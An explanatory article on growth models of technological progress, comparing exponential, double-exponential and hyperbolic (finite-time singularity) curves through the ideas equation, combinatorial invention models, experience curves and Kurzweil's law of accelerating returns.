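# Exponential learning or discontinuous takeoff: can accumulated knowledge sustain long-run technological progress?

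## Exponential, accelerating and discontinuous growth

Long-run technological progress is the growth of a society's useful knowledge, meaning the techniques, designs and scientific results that let people produce more or do new things. New knowledge builds on old knowledge, but economists, historians and AI researchers disagree about whether this can sustain progress, and at what pace. Knowledge might grow by a steady percentage each year, with new technologies taking over as old ones reach their limits. The growth rate might instead fall as discoveries get harder, or it might rise, either gradually over centuries or abruptly within a few years once machines do the research.

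People often fail to separate how fast progress is, whether its growth rate is rising, and whether it jumps. A growth rate is the proportional change of a quantity per year, and exponential growth is growth at a constant rate, whether high or low. The computer scientist Ed Felten gives two examples in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, a post on the blog of CITP, Princeton's technology-policy center. A bank account that earns 1% a year doubles in about 70 years. Computing capacity under Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in power every 18 months, grows about 60% a year. Both grow exponentially, and although computing capacity grows much faster, neither is accelerating in the sense of having a rising growth rate.

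### The growth equation

Most of the mathematics in this debate starts from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

A is the level of technology or knowledge, dA/dt is the amount it gains per year, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The power r, called the returns parameter, measures how strongly existing knowledge speeds up further gains. When A doubles, the yearly gain is multiplied by 2^r, so it doubles if r is 1, quadruples if r is 2, and rises by 41% if r is one half.

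Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, goes through the range. With r = 0 the level rises in a straight line, and with r below 0 it rises more slowly than that. Between 0 and 1 it outruns a straight line but falls behind every exponential; r = ½, for example, makes the level grow with the square of time. At r = 1 growth is exponential, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Above 1 it is hyperbolic: the growth rate climbs as a power of the level, and the formula becomes infinite at a finite date, a finite-time singularity. For every r other than 1 the solution is

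A(t) = [A₀^(1−r) + (1−r)kt]^(1/(1−r))

When r exceeds 1, the bracket shrinks over time, and the formula goes to infinity when the bracket reaches zero at t* = 1/((r−1)kA₀^(r−1)). Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, derives the same date for AI systems that take over the work of AI engineers.

To compare the curves, suppose three technologies start at level 1 and initially improve at 2% a year. The first keeps that rate forever, so A = e^(0.02t). The second has a growth rate that itself rises 1% a year, giving the double exponential A = exp[2(e^(0.01t) − 1)]. The third follows the growth equation with r = 2, so A = 1/(1 − 0.02t).

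| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.76 | 2.00 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 2.67 | 5.00 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 3.54 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 3.66 | infinite |
| 100 | 7.39 | 31.1 | no value |

After ten years the highest and lowest curves differ by little more than 2%, a gap that could easily go unnoticed in rough historical data. By year 49 the growth rates are 2%, 3.3% and 100% a year.

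Only the hyperbola becomes infinite in a finite time, because its doubling times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Its first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and this endless series adds up to exactly 50 years. On the exponential, every doubling takes 34.7 years. Doublings on the double exponential also get shorter (29.8 years, then 22.9, 18.6 and 15.7), but too slowly for their sum to be finite, so the curve has a finite value at every date.

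The Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* claims that "Positive feedback loops don't produce singularities; they produce exponentials". Mathematically, this is true only when feedback is exactly proportional to the level, r = 1. Stronger power-law feedback does produce a singularity in the formula. Between the two is a narrow zone that the growth equation cannot represent. The double exponential above falls in this zone because its growth rate rises with the logarithm of its level, dA/dt = A(0.02 + 0.01 ln A). Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* points out how narrow the zone is: multiplying A by a logarithm gives doubly exponential growth, but squaring the logarithm brings back the singularity. Anyone who models progress with A^r therefore assumes, before looking at any data, that all super-exponential growth ends in a singularity.

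Exponential growth needs r to be exactly 1, a condition economists call a knife-edge. The economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen used this condition to argue for exponential growth. If r is below 1, knowledge must have started from zero at some date in the finite past; if r is above 1, it becomes infinite at some date in the finite future. They found both implausible, which leaves r = 1. Sandberg objects that an abstract model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. He is right, and the same reply removes most of the knife-edge problem. If knowledge again starts at level 1 and initially grows at 2% a year, then after a century it reaches 6.2 with r = 0.9, 7.4 with r = 1 and 9.3 with r = 1.1, with the singularity in the last case still 400 years away. Expecting exponential progress for the next hundred years therefore requires only that r be near 1.

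The answer also depends on how progress is measured. If a quantity grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, and it is not always clear which of the two should count as progress. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that the number of first-rate scientific findings rises only with the logarithm of total investment, while the number of second-rate findings may rise in proportion to it. If investment grows exponentially, a count of breakthroughs would then grow linearly while a count of papers grew exponentially.

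### Two readings of "learning rate"

Some writers describe progress as "exponential growth of the learning rate". This phrase can describe two different curves, because "learning rate" can mean either the amount of knowledge people add each year or the percentage by which the stock of knowledge grows each year.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) distinguishes between absolute and relative growth in general. A quantity that grows from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4 has a constant relative growth rate because it doubles each time, but its absolute growth rises from 1 to 2 units per step. Exponential growth is therefore accelerating in absolute terms and steady in relative terms, so two people can describe the same curve in opposite ways and both be correct.

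Picture a library with 10,000 books that buys 200 in its first year. If it raises its purchases by 2% each year, the absolute speed grows exponentially and so does the collection, which reaches about 27,000 books after 50 years. If instead the percentage by which the collection grows rises by 1% a year, from 2% to 2.02% and so on, the shelves hold roughly 36,000 books by then and the gap keeps widening. In symbols, an absolute speed of s₀e^(gt) gives

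A(t) = A₀ + (s₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1),

which settles into exponential growth at rate g whatever the starting stock. A proportional speed of g₀e^(ht) gives

A(t) = A₀ exp[(g₀/h)(e^(ht) − 1)],

a double exponential. Neither formula becomes infinite at any finite date. Both readings appear side by side in the best-known text of the field, where Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, writes of a rate of progress that rises exponentially and then of a rate of exponential growth that itself grows exponentially.

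### The ideas equation

The growth equation leaves out the people who do the research. Economists include them, and also explain why the whole stock of knowledge belongs in the formula. Ideas are nonrivalrous, meaning that one person's use of an idea does not reduce anyone else's. Jones illustrates this in *Growth and Ideas* with a cryptographic method, which two people can use at once, unlike a car. Each researcher can therefore draw on everything that earlier researchers discovered.

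The equation that economists use for the production of ideas goes back to Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. In the notation of Ord it reads

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

- L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is.
- λ (lambda), which is at most 1, captures duplication of effort, or "stepping on toes". At λ = 1, twice as many researchers working at the same time find twice as much. At λ = 0.5 they find only 41% more, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.
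- β (beta), which is above 0, captures how much harder ideas get to find as the easy ones go, or "fishing out".

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of technology, δL^λA^(−β). With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as A rises; if β is 1, it halves each time technology doubles. The growth rate can stay constant only if the number of researchers keeps growing. If that number grows at a rate n, technology's growth rate settles at λn/β. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, technology grows 2% a year if the number of researchers grows 4% a year. Jones therefore concluded that long-run growth depends on population growth. Progress can stay exponential while ideas get steadily harder to find, as long as research effort keeps increasing. Meanwhile, research productivity, which is the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers, keeps falling.

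Whether progress slows or accelerates then depends mostly on how L behaves. If L stays fixed, the ideas equation is the growth equation with r = 1 − β, which is below 1, and progress slows. If L rises in proportion to A, then r = 1 + λ − β, and growth becomes hyperbolic whenever λ is larger than β. In the economist Michael Kremer's model of population history, which Sandberg summarizes, better technology feeds more people, and more people have more ideas. Ord shows that AI systems that do research would have a similar effect, since better AI would mean more research labor.

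### What "singularity" and "takeoff" can mean

Writers use "singularity" and "takeoff" for at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on another.

An infinity in a growth formula is a property of the model. Sandberg finds few people, if any, who think that progress in anything real will become infinite. He compares these infinities to those in the theory of gravity, which mark the point where the theory stops applying. In his view, a singularity in a growth model probably means that some other process will take over before that date. The standard example is world population. Thorstad recalls that a famous 1960 model predicted an infinite population by 2026 if hyperbolic growth continued, but population growth slowed. The Principia Cybernetica Web, a reference site on systems theory, also warns that a different choice of variable or data range can change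 the predicted date or eliminate it.

A jump in level and an abrupt change in growth rate are both discontinuities in a trend, but they have different consequences. Suppose a technology improves 2% a year. If its level jumps by 50% overnight and it then resumes its old pace, users get a one-time gain equal to about 20 years of ordinary progress. If its growth rate instead rises overnight from 2% to 10%, the difference is small at first, but the level overtakes the path with the jump after about five years and stays ahead. The hyperbola in the table is smooth until year 50, with neither kind of discontinuity, though an observer who looked only once every few decades might describe the last stretch as a break.

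The remaining meaning of "singularity" is a time beyond which prediction fails. Felten's post for Princeton CITP defines it as a moment when change becomes so rapid that people have no hope of understanding its implications. This definition doesn't imply any particular growth curve. When Thorstad writes of a "discontinuity in human history", he too means a change in humanity's situation, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and a smooth curve could lead there. Linear growth is enough for what Kendiukhov calls a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, but not for a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time.

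Sandberg found nine meanings in the literature and gave each a letter. The right-hand column applies the distinction between fast growth and a rising growth rate to each.

| Meaning | What it asserts | Must the growth rate rise? |
|---|---|---|
| A. Accelerating change | Technology grows exponentially or faster | No, a plain exponential qualifies |
| B. Self-improving technology | Better technology speeds up the development of newer technology | No, this can happen at any r above 0 |
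| C. Intelligence explosion | Smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | In most models, though Thorstad notes exponential ones |
| D. Superintelligence | A mind beyond the human level appears | No |
| E. Prediction horizon | The future becomes impossible to foresee | No |
| F. Phase transition | Society or life shifts to a new form of organization | No |
| G. Complexity disaster | Growing interconnection raises payoffs and instability until a crisis | In typical models, up to the crisis |
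| H. Inflexion point | Growth follows an S-curve, and the singularity is its midpoint | No, on a logistic curve it falls from the start |
| I. Infinite progress | Progress becomes infinitely fast in finite time | Yes |

He groups the main uses of "singularity" into accelerating change, the prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. Accelerating change is the troublesome meaning because it includes ordinary exponential growth, so someone who expects past steady progress to continue and someone who expects it to break can both say they believe in the singularity.

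### The four positions

Defenders of exponential progress argue that knowledge grows roughly in proportion to what people already know and that new technologies replace exhausted ones, so improvement continues at a fairly constant growth rate, without a singularity or a sharp break. Others argue that ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates, so progress slows unless research effort keeps expanding. Some researchers who study the very long run think the growth rate itself has risen over human history. Some researchers also think AI systems that can do AI research could raise the growth rate abruptly, within years or even months.

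## The case that accumulated knowledge keeps progress exponential

Defenders of steady exponential progress argue that inventors build new ideas out of old ones, and that feedback between tools and minds is nothing new. In the Foresight Institute post's example, a person with pencil and paper can multiply ten-digit numbers, which is very hard to do unaided, and a person with a computer and a search engine can do far more. People have always extended their intelligence this way, so machines that help design better machines would continue an old process. Felten, in his post for Princeton CITP, knows of no theoretical basis for expecting a literal singularity, and he writes that virtually nothing in the natural or human world grows faster than exponentially. This last claim is slightly overstated, since world population grew faster than exponentially for long stretches before its growth slowed.

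### History as a learning process

Christopher Magee, an engineer at MIT, and the systems scientist Tessaleno Devezas addressed this question in *How Many Singularities Are Near and How Will They Disrupt Human History?* (2011). Grinin, Grinin and Korotayev, in *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity*, place that paper in the debate over Kurzweil's singularity. Devezas also helped build a theory of how knowledge accumulates in whole societies, and Magee helped build one for inventions.

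Devezas developed his theory with the political scientist George Modelski. In *Social Change as a Millennial Learning Process of 250 Generations* (2003), they describe world history as a set of nested learning processes. The shortest lasts one human generation and the longest more than 250, which is over 7,500 years if a generation is 30 years, as Devezas counts it in *Fractal Evolution of the World System*. Kondratieff waves, which are long waves of innovation and economic growth, fall between these extremes, as do the cycles in which one leading world power succeeds another. Devezas uses generations as the unit because the replacement of one generation by the next is itself a learning process, and it carries the information for all the longer ones.

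The processes resemble each other because they all go through the same steps. *Long-Term Trends in World Politics* lists four: generate, cooperate, test and regenerate. Each period of global politics contains four long cycles, one for each step. Modelski (2013), in *Kondratieff Waves, Evolution and Globalization*, fits the rise of successive leading industries into the same cascade.

In Devezas and Modelski's mathematics, the learning rate sets the pace of social change. This alone does not predict endless exponential growth, and one of their results suggests that growth slows. They calculate that the current period in the formation of the world system is 80% complete and that its major features may already be in place. If the process follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve, its growth rate at that point is a fifth of what it was at the start. But they are describing the organization of world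 society, and settled institutions could keep producing new technology for a long time. Exponential growth in technology needs its own mechanism, and Magee's work offers one.

### Inventions as combinations of older ideas

Magee and colleagues collected 73 measures of performance in 28 fields of technology, from electric motors to magnetic resonance imaging. Performance tended to rise exponentially, at rates from 3% to 65% a year. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, later set out to explain this exponential pattern and why the rates differ.

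The basic unit in this argument is the operating idea, a piece of know-how that makes a device work better, rather than a piece of scientific understanding. Physicists can explain why light inside a dense material reflects completely when it strikes the surface at a shallow enough angle. Using this effect to carry light along a glass fiber is an operating idea, which engineers have applied in telecommunications, microscopy and fingerprinting. Inventors often find such ideas by analogy. The Wright brothers compared flying to cycling, where the rider has to keep balancing actively, then saw how birds steer with their wing tips, and then worked out how to warp a wing by twisting a cardboard box.

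The model turns this into arithmetic. Suppose there are N operating ideas. In each time step every idea gets, on average, one chance to combine with another, which makes N/2 attempts, and a share P of them succeeds. The stock then grows by the same percentage in every step:

N(t+1) = N(t)(1 + P/2)

N(t) = N₀e^(Kt), with K = ln(1 + P/2)

If a quarter of the attempts succeed, the stock grows 12.5% per step and K is 0.118.

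This first version lets inventors reuse the same few ideas forever, which Basnet and Magee consider unrealistic. They therefore add a rule that a combination can contain each basic idea only once. With n basic ideas, the number of possible combinations is 2ⁿ − 1, which is 31 for five basic ideas, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Under this rule, the stock of ideas grows exponentially at first, then slows and stops growing when inventors have tried every combination.

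Science provides the way out. The simulation contains ten scientific fields, each with a score for how much it can explain. Fields combine at random, and good combinations replace weaker theories, so total understanding, F, also grows roughly exponentially. Whenever F has grown by a factor R since the last new basic idea, science yields another one. But scientists also need instruments, as when better lens grinding gave astronomers better telescopes. The model therefore caps understanding in proportion to the stock of operating ideas:

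F_max = ZN

Here Z is a constant. Basnet and Magee ran nine versions, always with P at 0.25, and measured the average growth rate K in each:

| Basic ideas at the start | R = 1.5 | R = 3 | R = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.123 | 0.055 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.122 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.119 |

Seven runs come close to the theoretical value of 0.118. The two that start with five basic ideas and get new ones slowly progress in steps. Inventors exhaust the combinations, wait for science to supply new ideas, then advance and stall again. Basnet and Magee see a parallel with history, where centuries of halting progress gave way to sustained improvement in late 18th-century Britain.

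The equations also imply a condition for growth to last. Each new basic idea roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, but it arrives only after understanding has grown by the factor R. Once the cap on understanding takes effect, understanding can't grow faster than the stock of operating ideas. If R is below 2, the number of possible combinations still grows faster than the stock and progress can continue, but if R is above 2, the stock eventually catches up and growth stops for good. The runs with R at 3 or 5 were smooth because they had not yet used up the possible combinations. Nobody has measured R in the real world, and Basnet and Magee accept that the details of the exchange between science and technology are untestable.

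### Why some technologies improve faster than others

All fields draw on the same pool of ideas, so the model needs something else to explain why chips improve faster than engines. One factor is how strongly the parts of a device affect each other. A change that improves one component can spoil another, and engineers can use an idea only if the whole device gets better. Let d be the number of components that a change in one component affects, counting itself. Building on work by James McNerney and colleagues, Basnet and Magee write the number of ideas that engineers can actually use, S, as

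dS/dN = B/S^(d−1), which gives S = (BdN + 1)^(1/d)

where B is a constant close to 1. For large N, usable ideas grow as N^(1/d). When the pool of ideas doubles, a device with d = 1 gains twice as many usable ideas, while one with d = 3 gains only 26%.

The other factor is geometry, because performance Q often depends on a design dimension s raised to a power, Q = s^A. The capacity of a blast furnace grows with its volume, s³, and its cost mainly with its surface, s², so capacity per dollar grows in proportion to s, and A is 1. On a chip, smaller parts run faster and more of them fit in the same space, so computing speed per unit of volume grows as s⁻³. Making a furnace 10% larger therefore raises its capacity per dollar by about 10%, while making a chip's parts 10% smaller raises its computing speed per unit of volume by more than a third.

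Together these give the rate of improvement in field J:

K_J = |A_J| × K / d_J

Basnet and Magee think that d might range from 1 to about 6, and A for chips is three or four times that for engines. Together, these differences could make the fastest field improve 18 to 24 times as fast as the slowest, and the observed rates differ about 22-fold. The match is encouraging but proves little, because the upper limit for d is a guess. Chips improve about seven times faster than combustion engines, and scaling accounts for a factor of about three. Basnet and Magee acknowledge that two technologies are not a rigorous test and call for reliable scaling factors in at least ten.

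An earlier study by Benson and Magee found that fields with more patents did not improve faster. They compared scientific and technical knowledge to a rising sea that lifts every field, with each field's technical fundamentals determining how fast it improves. Basnet and Magee's model of how this knowledge grows contains an assumption that they call critical. Every idea gets a chance to combine in every step, so the number of attempts grows in proportion to the stock of ideas. Without more and more inventive effort, they write, growth would be "choked off".

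Suppose there are 100 ideas and 50 attempts per step at the start, and a quarter of attempts succeed. If the number of attempts grows in proportion to the stock of ideas, the stock reaches about 36,000 after 50 steps. If it stays at 50, the stock grows linearly and reaches 725. Basnet and Magee defend the assumption of proportional growth by pointing to the roughly exponential growth of patents, research spending and engineering graduates. These figures support the assumption for the past, but knowledge grows exponentially in this model only if the number of attempts does too.

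### How many combinations count

Ten ideas form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. In Basnet and Magee's model, inventors try only 5 of these pairs in the first case and 500 in the second. If they tried every pair, the model would predict explosive rather than exponential growth.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2016), in *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks*, work out the alternatives. If each invention has a single parent, for example when someone applies an existing device in a new field, the number of inventions N grows exponentially. If every pair has the same chance of producing an invention, the growth equation has r = 2:

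dN/dt = μN², so N(t) = 1/(μ(t* − t))

Here μ is the rate at which pairs succeed, and the formula becomes infinite at t* = 1/(μN₀).

Old inventions also go out of use. Solé and colleagues first let their influence fade gradually, at a speed γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, while each new invention draws on k older ones. The returns parameter becomes

r = k(1 − γ)

For pairs, the exponent is 2 without ageing, 1 when γ is one half and 0.5 when γ is three quarters. Exponential growth therefore again requires an exact value, because growth is explosive when γ is below one half and slower than exponential when it is above. If influence fades exponentially instead, inventions older than a certain age hardly contribute to new ones, and growth becomes linear however many parents each invention has. Solé and colleagues measure age by the number of later inventions, so a faster flow of inventions also makes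 old ones obsolete sooner. They call the growing mass of unusable inventions a "black hole".

We can't tell from patent counts which version is right. The total number of US patents filed from 1835 to 2010 curves upward, but Solé and colleagues cite an analysis of the same records which found that new technological capabilities appear ever more slowly while inventors keep recombining existing ones. Basnet and Magee cite work which found that patents grew exponentially both before and after 1870, but more slowly afterwards. This slowdown fits a limited number of attempts better than an approaching explosion, although patent counts are a poor measure of how useful the inventions are.

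The economist Martin Weitzman (1998) explained in *Recombinant Growth* why inventors would leave most combinations untried. Possible pairs multiply much faster than the people and money available to develop them, so in the long run the limit is society's capacity to work ideas up into something usable. A simplified version shows how this restores exponential growth. Suppose income is proportional to knowledge A, society spends a share s of its income on developing ideas, and each unit of new knowledge costs c. Then

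dA/dt = (s/c)A

and knowledge grows at the constant rate s/c. This result depends on c. If development costs rise as knowledge accumulates, the growth rate falls, however many combinations are waiting.

Charles Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023) derives exponential growth even when researchers can evaluate every combination of ingredients. With m ingredients there are 2^m recipes. Jones assumes that each recipe's usefulness is drawn at random from a thin-tailed distribution, in which outstanding recipes are extremely rare, and that only the best recipe matters. If the chance that a recipe scores above x is e^(−x), the best of M recipes scores about ln M, so the best of 2^m recipes scores about 0.69m. A hundred ingredients allow about 10³⁰ recipes, the best of which scores around 70. Doubling the ingredients to two hundred raises the number of recipes to about 10⁶⁰ but only doubles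 the best score.

Productivity in this model therefore rises in proportion to the number of ingredients, m, and grows exponentially only if m does. Jones attributes the exponential growth in m to a growing number of researchers. If the distribution were fat-tailed, with the chance of exceeding x falling only as x^(−a), the best recipe's productivity would be about 2^(m/a), and the same growth in m would make productivity grow double-exponentially.

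Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, let the combinations explode. Their goal is to explain why human technology changed so little for so long and then took off in the Industrial Revolution. If there are M kinds of goods, people can combine any number i of them, and

M(t+1) = M(t) + P Σ αᵢ C(M(t), i)

where C(M, i) is the number of ways to choose i goods out of M, αᵢ is the chance that such a combination works, which falls as i rises, and P sets the overall pace. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, analyze a random version of this process. Their starting point for human technology is Australopithecus, with perhaps a dozen simple stone tools.

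With 12 tools at the start, αᵢ equal to 0.01 to the power i, P equal to 0.001 a year and time treated as continuous, the first new tool takes thousands of years to appear. The count takes about 64,000 years to reach 24 and about 219,000 years from the start to reach 500. It then doubles to 1,000 in about 700 years, and the formula gives an infinite number of tools five years later. While the count rises from 12 to 24, the growth rate stays close to 0.0011% a year, so anyone living then would have seen very slow exponential growth and no sign of the later acceleration. A long record of exponential growth is therefore weaker evidence that growth will stay exponential than it seems.

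Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues place no limit on how many combinations people can examine, and they count each success as a full addition to the stock. Steel and colleagues compare the result with world economic output over the past 2,000 years, which also stayed low for a long time and then shot up. They note that rapid population growth in the same period is a simpler explanation.

| Model | How combinations become progress | Result |
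|---|---|---|
| Basnet and Magee | Attempts grow in proportion to the stock of ideas | Exponential, if science adds basic ideas fast enough |
| Solé and colleagues, pairs without ageing | Every pair can produce an invention | Finite-time singularity |
| Solé and colleagues, exponential ageing | Only recent inventions combine | Linear in the long run |
| Weitzman | Income limits how many ideas society can develop | Exponential, at constant development cost |
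| Jones | The best recipe counts, and great ones are very rare | Exponential, if ingredients grow exponentially |
| Koppl, Kauffman and colleagues | Every workable combination adds to the stock | Long plateau, then explosion |

All of these models assume that new ideas are combinations of old ones, so that assumption cannot explain why only some of them produce exponential growth. Growth depends on how many combinations people have the resources to try and how much the successful ones add. Every model that produces exponential growth includes some resource or effort that itself grows exponentially.

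### Experience curves and growing production

Costs tell a similar story. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found that the cost of building an airplane fell by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubled. In symbols, unit cost C depends on cumulative production X as

C = C₀X^(−w)

where C₀ is the cost of the first unit and w measures how quickly costs fall. The formula has no date in it, so it predicts nothing about progress per year until someone specifies how fast production grows. If cumulative production grows exponentially, X = X₀e^(gt), then

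C(t) = C₀X₀^(−w)e^(−wgt)

and cost falls exponentially at the rate wg. The engineer Devendra Sahal showed this in 1979. Basnet and Magee draw on his result when they say that Wright's formula can also describe a series of new designs over time, but only if the amount produced grows exponentially.

Suppose cumulative output grows 30% a year and cost falls 20% with each doubling, which makes w about 0.322. Multiplying w by ln 1.3, which is about 0.262, gives 0.084, so cost falls about 8% a year and halves roughly every eight years.

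If annual production were constant instead, an industry with the same experience curve and ten years' worth of past output would take 10 years to double its cumulative output, 20 years to double it again and 40 years for the third doubling. After those 70 years the product would cost 51% of what it did at the start, compared with about 0.3% if production had grown by 30% a year. Each doubling lowers the cost by the same percentage in both cases, but the yearly improvement is steady only if production grows exponentially. Falling costs also attract more buyers, so some of the growth in production may be a result of the learning rather than a separate cause.

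If output grew 30 percent a year for 70 years, it would multiply about 95 million times, and hardly any product's market could grow that much. Once an industry reaches the limits of its market, it moves slowly along its experience curve, however well the curve holds. Exponential progress then depends on new products or technologies.

### How S-curves can add up to an exponential

Single technologies also run out of technical improvements. In a model by John Muth that Basnet and Magee describe, factory workers search at random for better methods within a fixed set of possibilities. They often succeed at first, but later searches rarely do, and improvement eventually stops. Defenders of exponential progress accept this but argue that another technology then takes over. The economist Joseph Schumpeter described capitalism as a process of creative destruction, in which innovations displace existing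 products until better innovations displace them. A new product may be worse at first. Clayton Christensen found that disruptive products often begin in a small niche and improve until they overtake the market leader.

A series of S-curves can form an exponential envelope, meaning that the curve touching their tops rises exponentially. Suppose each technology has a ceiling c times as high as the one before and arrives T years later. The envelope then grows at the rate

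g = ln c / T

If each new technology has ten times the potential of its predecessor and arrives 20 years later, the envelope rises about 12% a year. Actual progress speeds up and slows down between replacements, but it follows the same trend over several generations of technology.

For the envelope to be exponential, both the ratio between ceilings and the time between replacements have to stay constant. If each new ceiling is higher by a fixed amount instead of a fixed factor, the envelope is a straight line. If replacements take 20 years, then 30, then 40, growth slows down. If each wait is half as long as the one before, starting from 20 years, all the replacements fit into 40 years and the formula reaches a singularity. S-curves can add up to nearly any shape, so splitting a past exponential trend into S-curves does not show that the next replacement will arrive on time.

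In Basnet and Magee's simulations, each new basic idea from science roughly doubles the number of possible combinations, which could keep progress going. But the two runs that repeatedly stalled while waiting for new basic ideas grew less than half as fast as the others.

Computing is the favorite example because its trend has outlasted any one technology. Felten counts 33 doublings in roughly fifty years of Moore's law, about a ten-billion-fold increase. According to the encyclopedia article *Technological singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec proposed in 1998 that the exponential could be extended back to computing technologies before the integrated circuit. Kurzweil makes the same argument with five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon* (2025) models the development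 of AI as a series of logistic curves. How regularly new technologies have replaced old ones in other fields is a historical question.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil starts from the same premises, that technology helps create better technology and that new technologies replace exhausted ones, but he arrives at a faster growth curve. In a short derivation in his 2001 essay, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V is the power of its computers. More knowledge makes computers better (V = aW), and better computers help people add knowledge faster (dW/dt = bV). Substituting gives dW/dt = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth.

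He then adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, E = E₀e^(ct). If new knowledge depends on both spending and computer power, dW/dt = bEV, the solution is a double exponential:

W(t) = W₀ exp[(abE₀/c)(e^(ct) − 1)]

The second exponential comes entirely from the growing budget. In terms of the ideas equation, Kurzweil assumes that λ is 1 and β is 0, so doubling effort doubles discoveries and ideas never get harder to find. With any β above 0, the same exponentially growing effort eventually produces only exponential growth. Kurzweil and Jones therefore disagree about one number, β, and the evidence on falling research productivity bears directly on it.

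Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* offers some support for Kurzweil. He writes that innovation looks exponential in the short term, but his review of two centuries of information transmission found that speeds rose much faster than exponentially. Inventors transformed communication more thoroughly than most fields, so this one measure is weak evidence about technology in general.

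*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil's most famous figure, his prediction that the 21st century will bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" instead of 100. He assumes that the speed of progress doubles every decade. If the first decade runs at twice the speed of the year 2000, the second at four times and so on, ten decades add up to 20,460 years of progress at the speed of 2000. Exponential growth in absolute speed goes with exponential growth in technology itself, so the figure can be derived without the double exponential.

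The historian Michael Bess argues in *Appendix L* that taking Kurzweil literally soon leads to absurdity, but his calculation treats equal amounts of progress as doublings. Kurzweil estimates that the achievements of the whole 20th century would fit into 20 years at the speed of 2000. He then expects another 20 years' worth of progress at that speed to take 14 years, and the same amount again to take 7. Bess instead has the process double in 14 years, double again in 7, and so on. If doubling times kept halving like this, they would add up to 28 years, at which point the formula would become infinite. With a speed that doubles every decade, however, successive blocks of 20 years' worth of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These times keep getting shorter, but their sum has no limit, so the formula has no singularity. Bess's broader objection, that exponential growth is unsustainable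 in practice, still applies, and Kurzweil answers it with the succession of S-curves.

Kurzweil defines "the singularity" as a period in which change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. Neither of his curves reaches infinity at any date, so its date depends on his judgment of how much change is enough.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who reviewed Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, thinks the whole sequence of technologies will itself follow an S-curve. Kurzweil based his trend partly on 28 milestones in the history of the universe that Modis had collected. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, Modis (2024) calculates that an exponential trend through these milestones would have produced five more by now, but he sees none. He notes elsewhere that the same trend implies more milestones in 2025 alone than in the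 entire 20th century.

This counts against Kurzweil's claim that breakthroughs come ever more frequently, but much less against steady exponential progress. If each milestone multiplies humanity's capabilities by a similar factor, a constant growth rate would space milestones evenly, and a few decades without one would be unremarkable. The count also depends on what Modis accepts as a milestone, and people can reasonably disagree about whether recent AI systems qualify. His own S-curve puts the next two milestones around 2033 and 2078.

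## The case that progress slows as knowledge grows

Past exponential progress may have come less from accumulated knowledge than from steady growth in the number of researchers. Economists who hold this view agree that new ideas build on old ones, but they think each 1% improvement takes more work than the last.

### Why steady growth needs growing effort

In the ideas equation, technology grows at the rate g = δL^λA^(−β), where L is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology. If the number of researchers grows at the rate n, then g itself changes at the rate

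(dg/dt)/g = λn − βg

Additional researchers raise g and the rising level of technology lowers it, until the two effects cancel at Jones's long-run rate:

g = λn/β

The growth rate g rises when it is below this value and falls when it is above it, so the economy moves toward this value from any starting point. The value does not depend on the constant δ, the productivity of each researcher. Making every researcher twice as productive, or moving a larger share of the population into research, would lift technology to a higher path without changing its long-run growth rate. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, because research within the economy drives progress but the long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given.

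Take λ = 1 and β = 3. If the number of researchers grows 4.5% a year, technology grows 1.5% a year and doubles every 46 years, during which the number of researchers multiplies by eight. If the number of researchers instead stays fixed from the start,

A(t) = A₀(1 + 0.045t)^(1/3)

and technology rises only as the cube root of time. The first doubling takes 156 years and the next takes 1,244, because each doubling needs eight times as many researcher-years as the one before.

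The slowdown can take a long time to show. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates how long technology growth of 2% a year would take to fall halfway to a long-run rate of 1%. It would take 14 years if β is 3, 41 years if β is 1 and 203 years if β is 0.2. With a low β, a surge in research could keep growth above its long-run rate for generations.

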